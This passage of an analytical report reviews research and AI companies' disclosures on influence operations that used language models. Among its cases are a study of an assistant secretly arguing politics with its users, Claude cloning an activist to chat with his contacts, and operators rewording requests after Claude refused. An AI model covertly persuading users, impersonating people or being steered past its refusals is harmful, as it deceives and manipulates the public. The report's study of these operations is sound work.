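A public reply also reaches people who only read the discussion. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (Donati and Song, 2026) measured how comments affect these readers. The researchers paid to show about a million Americans Facebook posts by a racial justice organisation, with two supportive comments, two opposing comments or no comments under each post. The comments came from real users. Opposing comments increased reactions, comments and shares by about 43 percent compared with no comments, while supportive ones had little effect.

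In a separate survey experiment, Donati and Song found that opposing comments made readers' attitudes less progressive and cut their donations to the organisation by 7.2 percent. An operator could get a similar result by commenting under a rival's advertisement, with the rival paying for the audience. But on Facebook, people had to expand the post to read the comments, and only about three in 1,000 did. The page's owner can also hide hostile comments.

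Small gestures might help an operator start a conversation. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) had Reddit accounts give users symbolic awards, some with praise for their logic or moral integrity. The awards did not make people more active, but they encouraged users to communicate directly with each other. The researchers suggest that people may resist simple manipulation like this but may not resist a scheme that simulates human conversation. They did not test such a scheme.

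### Persuasion inside a chatbot that people already use

A company that runs a popular chatbot has no recruitment costs, because its users start the conversations. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested whether such a company could secretly change its users' opinions. The researchers built a general-purpose assistant and paid 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks, they instructed some voters' assistants to argue against the voter's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Another group used an ordinary assistant and had one openly persuasive chat about basic income at the end.

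| Method | Effect in standard deviations | Change in support for a $1,500 monthly income |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 1 point (−1.6 to 3.7) |
| One openly persuasive chat | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) | 21 points (17 to 25) |

The assistant rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and after five weeks only a third of users had encountered the subject. The researchers then added economic news and suggested questions to the app, but 40 percent of users still never encountered it. Exposure was this low even though the researchers paid people to have at least ten conversations a week and chose a subject related to jobs and money. An assistant would have even fewer chances to bring up elections, which made up about half a percent of American conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026.

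Lack of exposure explains only part of the weak result. Among users whose assistant made its argument, the estimated effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations. The assistant's passing mentions of basic income had a median length of 54 words, compared with 212 words from the chatbot in the open chat. The comparison also favours the open chat because the researchers measured its effect immediately. Among people who had an opening in the day before the final survey, the effect on those who heard the argument was about two-fifths as large as the open chat's.

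Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the political risk from chatbots. We can't use their result to decide how far to discount the estimated effect of a chat that someone joins through an advertisement, because that person knows the subject and has chosen to discuss it. But the result does show that an operation that avoids the cost of recruitment can also lose most of the persuasive effect, if people come to the chatbot for something else.

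Even a shift of one percentage point would mean 10,000 people for every million users, at almost no cost to the company. But users of the persuasive assistant rated it as more biased and were less willing to keep using it, so the company would risk losing customers. An influence operator without a popular chatbot would first have to build one and attract users, and would then risk driving them away too.

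## What operators have built with language models

If private conversation persuaded people more cheaply than posts do, some operators should have switched to it by now. The best evidence of what operators have built comes from AI companies' reports on customers they ban. Five reports that Anthropic and OpenAI published between February and October 2026 describe 18 covert influence operations. All 18 produced static content, and only one also used a model to hold private political conversations with members of the audience.

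That count leaves out the fake dating apps and the attempt to recruit informants in Syria, which Anthropic classed as fraud and surveillance.

### Nine operations that used Claude

Half of the 18 cases come from Anthropic's September 2026 report. Anthropic does not sort its cases by format, so the format column below is an interpretation of its descriptions.

| Operation | Sponsor or operator | Format | Scale | Breakout category |
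|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio in the Central African Republic | Russian state-aligned group | Static | Daily broadcasts on one FM station | Four |
| Fake local news on six continents | French advertising agency | Static, rewritten for each country | 8,913 articles on about 70 sites | Two |
| Malaysian election platform | Technology company in Istanbul | Static, tailored by constituency | About 1,000 fake X accounts | Two |
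| Articles and scripts for RT, Sputnik and RIA Novosti | Staff and contractors of Russian state media | Static | Four Claude accounts | None given |
| "Soft war" propaganda | Three Iranian state institutions | Static | More than 100 channels on Iranian platforms | Three |
| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | One supporter of an opposition party | Static | 1,500 headlines and 300 stories | Three |
| Impersonation of an Iranian activist | Exiled opposition movement | Static, tailored and interactive | Profiles of dozens of people in Iran | Two |
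| Political tweets in Kenya | One local marketer | Static | Batches of 50 tweets | One |
| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | Officials of the United Arab Emirates | Static, with some tailored documents | About 300 fake influencer accounts | Three |

Some operators automated their work without including a step for replying to people. In Bangladesh, one program had Claude write 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image descriptions at a time, and another could schedule YouTube videos a month ahead. The Kenyan marketer asked for exactly 50 tweets per batch. The same template was also used to advertise shops, with a link in every fifth post.

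Operators also gave Claude a lot of office work. The Russian-speaking coordinator of the Central African operation used it to write employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. Claude also wrote criteria for scoring the radio station's journalists. The operators scored the journalists' articles themselves, then asked Claude which staff to keep or fire. When Claude objected that the criteria were politically weighted, the coordinator gave them neutral names and carried on. This kind of help lowers an organisation's running costs whether it publishes static posts or holds personalised conversations.

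The campaign that Anthropic traced to UAE officials concentrated on a few influential people, as the middle view predicts, but it approached them through documents. The operator used Claude to profile 18 members of the European Parliament and to write testimony for two people to read at the UN Human Rights Council. Neither speech was to mention the UAE. Anthropic describes the testimony as delivered in a live session in its summary of trends, but says in its account of the case that it could not confirm this.

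### Seventy news sites in search of readers

LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency, ran about 70 websites that posed as independent local newsrooms. It registered their domains within ten weeks in mid-2025. Each site had its own X account and fictitious journalists, and the agency used about 250 commenting accounts to promote the articles.

The agency's software sent Claude templated requests that set each article's length and layout and asked for three or four links to other pages on the same site. Such links can help a site rise in search results. Claude wrote some articles from scratch and based others on real journalists' work. It sometimes rewrote one story with opposite political slants for different audiences, or added a political angle to a story that had none.

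The network's politics changed with its clients, according to Anthropic, which could not identify any of them. One client may have had a stake in the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo. The sites published 318 articles about Congo, most of them favourable to its government. On September 11, 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict within three minutes of each other.

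The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, an average of 127 per site. Most of the articles that Anthropic identified drew little visible engagement. If each article took 3,000 tokens of reading and writing, Claude could have produced them all for about $18 at the September 2026 average price of 68 cents per million tokens. The 70 web addresses would have cost about $700, at $10 each.

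Anthropic says it stopped the operation before the network could build an audience. But the sites were publishing by September 2025, and the report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted from December onwards, so the network had nearly three months or more to find readers. A genuine news site might also struggle to find readers that quickly. The case therefore shows that cheap articles do not attract readers by themselves, but it does not show what the network could have achieved in a year.

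### Voter records for 222 constituencies

BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a company in Istanbul, had much better information about its audience. It sold a system for manipulating Malaysian politics that its documents called a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem". With Claude's help, the company combined census figures, electoral data and millions of voter records to find sensitive issues of race, religion and royalty in each of Malaysia's 222 parliamentary constituencies.

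The operator used the data to decide which issues to raise in which constituency. It had enough data to try writing to voters individually, but Anthropic describes no such messages, and no chatbot that talked to voters. Choosing issues by constituency was a reasonable use of the data, since experiments have found that personal data adds little to how persuasive a political message is.

The system also managed about a thousand fake X accounts. Each account went through a warm-up period to look genuine before it joined a campaign, and the software kept changing the accounts' IP addresses. Customers could choose how many artificial views each target received. Anthropic saw one request for a million views on the prime minister's account but does not name a client.

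Artificial views do not expose anyone to a message, though they could help indirectly by misleading X's ranking system or impressing a client. The company's dashboards counted likes and views, and showed figures in the millions for one senior official's account. Anthropic could not verify those figures.

The rest of the system was more conventional. The company used Claude to rewrite real Malaysian reporting, which it published under invented names on a fake news site, "Malaysia Pulse". The site also reprinted articles from Russian and Chinese state media without crediting them. The company also used Claude to prepare dossiers of invented allegations against an opposition politician and civil-society groups. When Claude refused some of these requests, the user proposed milder wording and continued. Anthropic found no sign that any of the content spread beyond the company's own accounts.

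### A chatbot in place of a real activist

Supporters of the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an exiled opposition group, ran the one operation that held live political conversations. At least four of the people involved worked for media outlets of the group's political wing. They shared an AI agent called "Viktor", which ran on Claude and kept long-term memory files with lists of banned words, approved sources and ways to avoid detection.

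The operators cloned a real activist's Telegram account. They had Claude read about 8,400 of his posts to copy his style, told it in Persian that it was now him, and used it to talk about politics with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise the account was AI-assisted.

Claude also analysed 51,944 archived messages from these conversations and wrote psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. If there were 50 people, that would be about a thousand messages each, compared with an average of 14 per chat in the large British persuasion experiments. The activist may have written some of the messages before the impersonation began, so the figure doesn't show how long Claude kept each conversation going.

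Because the activist's contacts already trusted him, the operators did not have to pay to attract strangers. They were also trying to recruit in a country where their movement cannot work openly, so even one contact could be valuable.

The operators also sent some static messages. The impersonator sent the same invented news headline to more than 30 contacts at once. The operators ran networks of Instagram accounts whose early posts avoided naming the MEK, and made videos in which AI-generated "ordinary Iranians" promoted its programme. The MEK's satellite television and radio also carried material.

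The impersonation sent its fake headline to roughly as many people as would carefully read one Telegram post from the Russian state-media operation. That post had about 2,000 views, which gives about 30 careful readers at the earlier invented rate of one per 67 views. The impersonation was therefore worth the effort only if the people who received the headline mattered far more than ordinary readers, or if a message from a friend is much more persuasive than one from a stranger. The chatbot experiments did not test messages that seemed to come from a friend.

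Anthropic placed the operation in Category Two because the movement distributed its content through its own media and supporting accounts. The rating does not measure whether the private conversations worked, and Anthropic does not report whether anyone changed their mind or joined the movement.

### Personas for long-term engagement

An earlier case came closer to mass conversation with strangers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a commercial operation with more than 100 personas on X and Facebook, each with its own political leanings. When a real user posted, Claude decided whether a persona should like, share, comment on or ignore the post. It also wrote the comments in the appropriate language.

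The operation served clients in several countries and engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts, or at least a hundred or so per persona. None of its content went viral. The operator preferred to maintain a long-term presence and promote moderate political views, as the researchers who warn about AI swarms expect. The operation found people to interact with for free because they were already posting.

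However, engagement can mean anything from a like to a long exchange. Anthropic does not say how many of the real users answered, or how often a persona replied more than once to the same person. The case shows that an operator can automate the choice of whom to approach, but it does not show whether many conversations followed. In its 2026 report, Anthropic says it has since found larger and more sophisticated operations, but it does not describe any of the nine operations as building relationships with strangers this way.

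The most ambitious plans come from GoLaxy, a Beijing company that grew out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Brett Benson and Brett Goldstein of Vanderbilt University uncovered 399 pages of its internal documents, which became public in August 2025. *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026) reports that GoLaxy collects people's social media data to build profiles of them, which it uses to manipulate them through adaptable AI personas. In an essay quoted by Schneier in *Details About Chinese Surveillance and Propaganda Companies*, the two researchers write that these personas can engage people "in what appears to be a conversation".

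The campaigns GoLaxy reportedly carried out were simpler than what it claims its system can do. The AI Incident Database's *GoLaxy* entry summarises reports that the company tracked 180,000 Twitter accounts in 2020 to counter opposition to Hong Kong's National Security Law, and that it amplified praise in a campaign in 2022 and 2023. Neither task requires a persona that can hold a conversation, and the first came more than two years before ChatGPT. Vanderbilt University's *AI propaganda has arrived* (2025) says only that GoLaxy "apparently" deployed AI-driven campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan.

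GoLaxy had also compiled profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American political figures and thought leaders. Benson and Goldstein saw this as preparation for possible operations in the United States, but the active campaigns they knew of appeared confined to the Indo-Pacific. Such profiles have many uses, including ordinary monitoring, so they are weak evidence of a plan to chat with the people profiled.

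The documents are also partly advertising, so GoLaxy had reason to exaggerate in them. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) reports that they present the company's propaganda system as a comprehensive solution. Accounts of its customers conflict. Defense One (2025) reports that the documents indicate work with senior Chinese intelligence, party and military bodies, while The Wire China's *GoLaxy in the News* (2025) notes that the company denies any affiliation with a government agency.

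Two Six Technologies, an American contractor, has found that Russian and Chinese accounts are becoming more human-like. The company sells in this field, so it gains if customers take the threat seriously. Its finding is also consistent with both personalised conversation and static posting, since a more convincing persona helps with either.

### OpenAI's cases from 2026

OpenAI's reports describe the other nine operations. The names are mostly OpenAI's own.

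| Operation | Main output | Contact with real people | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trolling Stone (February) | Articles and comments defending an alleged Russian cult leader | Replies under a magazine's posts | Low Four |
| No Bell (February) | Articles on African news sites by an academic who does not seem to exist | None described | Low Four |
| Fish Food (February) | Posts for X and Telegram accounts | None described | High Three |
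| "Cyber special operations" (February) | Mass posting against China's critics | Abusive replies | None given |
| Data Center Bandwagon (June) | Comments and comic strips about electricity prices | Messages for a YouTuber | None given |
| Tech and Tariffs (June) | Short comments and political cartoons | Harassment of dissidents | One |
| International Burke Institute (August) | Posts promoting a supposed expert community | Replies to Substack users | Low Three |
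| Dark Clark (October) | Fake audio, forged documents and a front organisation's research | Recruitment of local staff | Five |
| Bogus Bylines (October) | Articles by seven fake journalists | Pitches to editors | Four |

The two June campaigns, both probably Chinese, show how little some operators' methods have changed. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes users who requested short, colloquial comments in bulk. One group posed as Americans and blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. The other asked for cartoons that showed Donald Trump but never Xi Jinping. One of its members called the accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for accounts that flood a platform with comments. Most of the posts OpenAI found drew little or no engagement.

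The first group wanted to do more than flood platforms. In a work report they had ChatGPT edit, its members proposed building believable Facebook personas with everyday lives, joining groups and buying advertisements. Such personas could later hold conversations, but the members described them as a way to reach more people and avoid deletion.

Operators who replied to real people seldom seem to have been trying to change their minds through long conversations. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) covers the International Burke Institute, which claimed to be based in Israel and listed famous scholars as its experts. OpenAI checked 36 articles published under experts' names on the institute's website and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet. The operators used ChatGPT to write replies to Substack users on many subjects, and the replies typically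 asked the user to follow the institute's channel.

The Chinese "cyber special operations" used replies to silence people. A user linked to law enforcement described how operators had insulted Hui Bo, a government critic, until he argued back. The operators then claimed to have filed thousands of complaints about his answers. OpenAI could not confirm the complaints, but X had restricted Hui's account by late November 2025. This tactic only requires making the target angry enough to argue, so the operator doesn't need a persuasive chatbot.

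Operators privately contacted mainly people who could help distribute their content or do some of the work. The Iranian operators of Bogus Bylines wrote to editors. The Data Center Bandwagon group drafted messages encouraging a YouTuber to talk about failures of American policy. Dark Clark's operators invented a woman called Mia Clark to head a Latin American think tank, the Social Research Center, and hired local researchers who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. This fits the middle view that conversation is worth the effort for a few useful people, although OpenAI's reports do not show that a chatbot conducted any of the exchanges by itself.

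OpenAI also gave Dark Clark the highest rating, Category Five, according to *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (Johnson, 2026). The operators spread a fake recording in which a Ukrainian consul seemed to insult Ecuadorians. During protests in Bolivia in May 2026, they released another, in which a supposed employee of the state water company said that the government was about to declare an emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government denied it. Everyone who heard a recording heard the same words, so the most successful of the 18 operations, at least by OpenAI's rating, relied on static content.

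Antoniuk reports that OpenAI thought its two October cases "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier.

### Where the audiences came from

The clearest evidence on reach comes from the Fish Food operation, which was linked to Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X. One user had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. The most popular had more than 150,000 views, on an account with over 600,000 followers. The least popular had 57 views, on an account with 827 followers. This evidence is largely anecdotal because there were only six tweets. But they all came from the same model and prompt, so the quality of the model cannot easily explain why one got more than 2,600 times as many views as another.

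Similarly, most of the content Anthropic found across its nine cases had little or no authentic engagement, and the widest real audiences came through state media, including radio and global television. In the Central African Republic, the operation could use Radio Lengo Songo, which investigators at All Eyes on Wagner say the Wagner Group created in 2017. The operators also got material onto the national broadcaster by giving places on a Russian training programme for journalists in exchange for airtime. In Iran, an institution in Mashhad paid for campaigns on more than 100 channels and had dozens of activists repackage the security services' public reports under personas with no visible link to the services.

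These operators reached people through money, broadcasting and existing followers. A better language model would have saved them some writing, but it would not have provided a channel like the French agency's radio station.

Five of the 18 operations reached Category Four or higher, and all five got static content into the press or onto the radio. However, the scale measures public spread, so even a very successful private chatbot would score low on it.

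Companies also apply the categories differently from Nimmo, who designed the scale. Under his definitions, an operation that posts on several platforms but doesn't spread on any of them belongs in Category Two. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several channels and platforms, although it found no evidence that they reached a wider audience. The ratings help distinguish a Kenyan hashtag from a rumour that a government has to deny, but small differences in rating mean little.

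### What the companies cannot see

The 18 cases are not a random sample of influence operations. Even if they were, one case in 18 would be compatible with a true share of anywhere from almost zero to about 27 percent. The way the cases became public adds further uncertainty, because it could bias the observed share upward in some respects and downward in others.

Companies choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its cases are not typical and that it picked "the most notable and novel threat activity" it had found. A chatbot that secretly debates politics with voters would surely qualify, so Anthropic would probably have reported several if it had found them. This selection should therefore make personalised conversation look more common than it is.

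A company that provides a language model may catch mass posting more often than personalised conversation, even when both happen on its own model. A request for 50 tweets that look like spontaneous public opinion is openly deceptive, but a request to continue a friendly conversation in the voice of a retired teacher resembles what many honest customers ask for, such as role-play or help with a novel. An operator could also keep the political instructions vague.

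A company also sees only the part of an operation that uses its model. The No Bell user wrote prompts for Google's Gemini as well. The Burke Institute's articles did not come from OpenAI's models. The Chinese "cyber special operations", which had at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, ran models such as DeepSeek and Qwen on their own computers. OpenAI would not have seen any chats that used those models.

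The disclosed operations may also be a small part of the total. *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026) cites an allegation by X's head of product that China controls 5 to 10 million accounts on that platform alone. Ohlberg does not vouch for the figure, but even if it is a hundred times too high, China would still control tens of thousands of accounts there, far more than the individual Chinese campaigns in these reports are known to have used.

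Once content leaves the model, AI companies depend on what they can find in public. Anthropic writes that its "visibility into these operations ends once it's live". Investigators can search for a tweet and see its view count, but they cannot search private Telegram chats. They can therefore document static campaigns' failures in detail, but a conversational campaign could succeed or fail without anyone outside it knowing.

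Early bans also affect the results. A company that removes an operation still under construction will find few readers, and it can present the small audience as a success for its safeguards. Its other interests can influence what it publishes. OpenAI's June report covered propaganda against data centres, which the company needs, and false claims about its own product. OpenAI's motives do not affect the evidence it published, such as matching posts on X, but they might affect which operations it chooses to report.

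An AI company sometimes sees more than outsiders do, because operators describe their work to the chatbot. Huo (2026) writes in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* that Dark Clark's reports to superiors revealed campaigns nobody had attributed to Russia. No such report in the 18 cases describes a large chatbot campaign aimed at ordinary voters. This is some evidence against there being many undetected campaigns of that kind, but only among operators who use an American model to write their internal reports.

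Messaging services could find operations that AI companies miss. An operator can run a model in private, but its personas still need accounts on Telegram, WhatsApp or a similar service to reach people. Even without reading messages, a service could look for accounts that start hundreds of conversations with strangers and reply at all hours. A well-run impersonation with 30 contacts would be much harder to spot because its activity would look like that of someone messaging friends.
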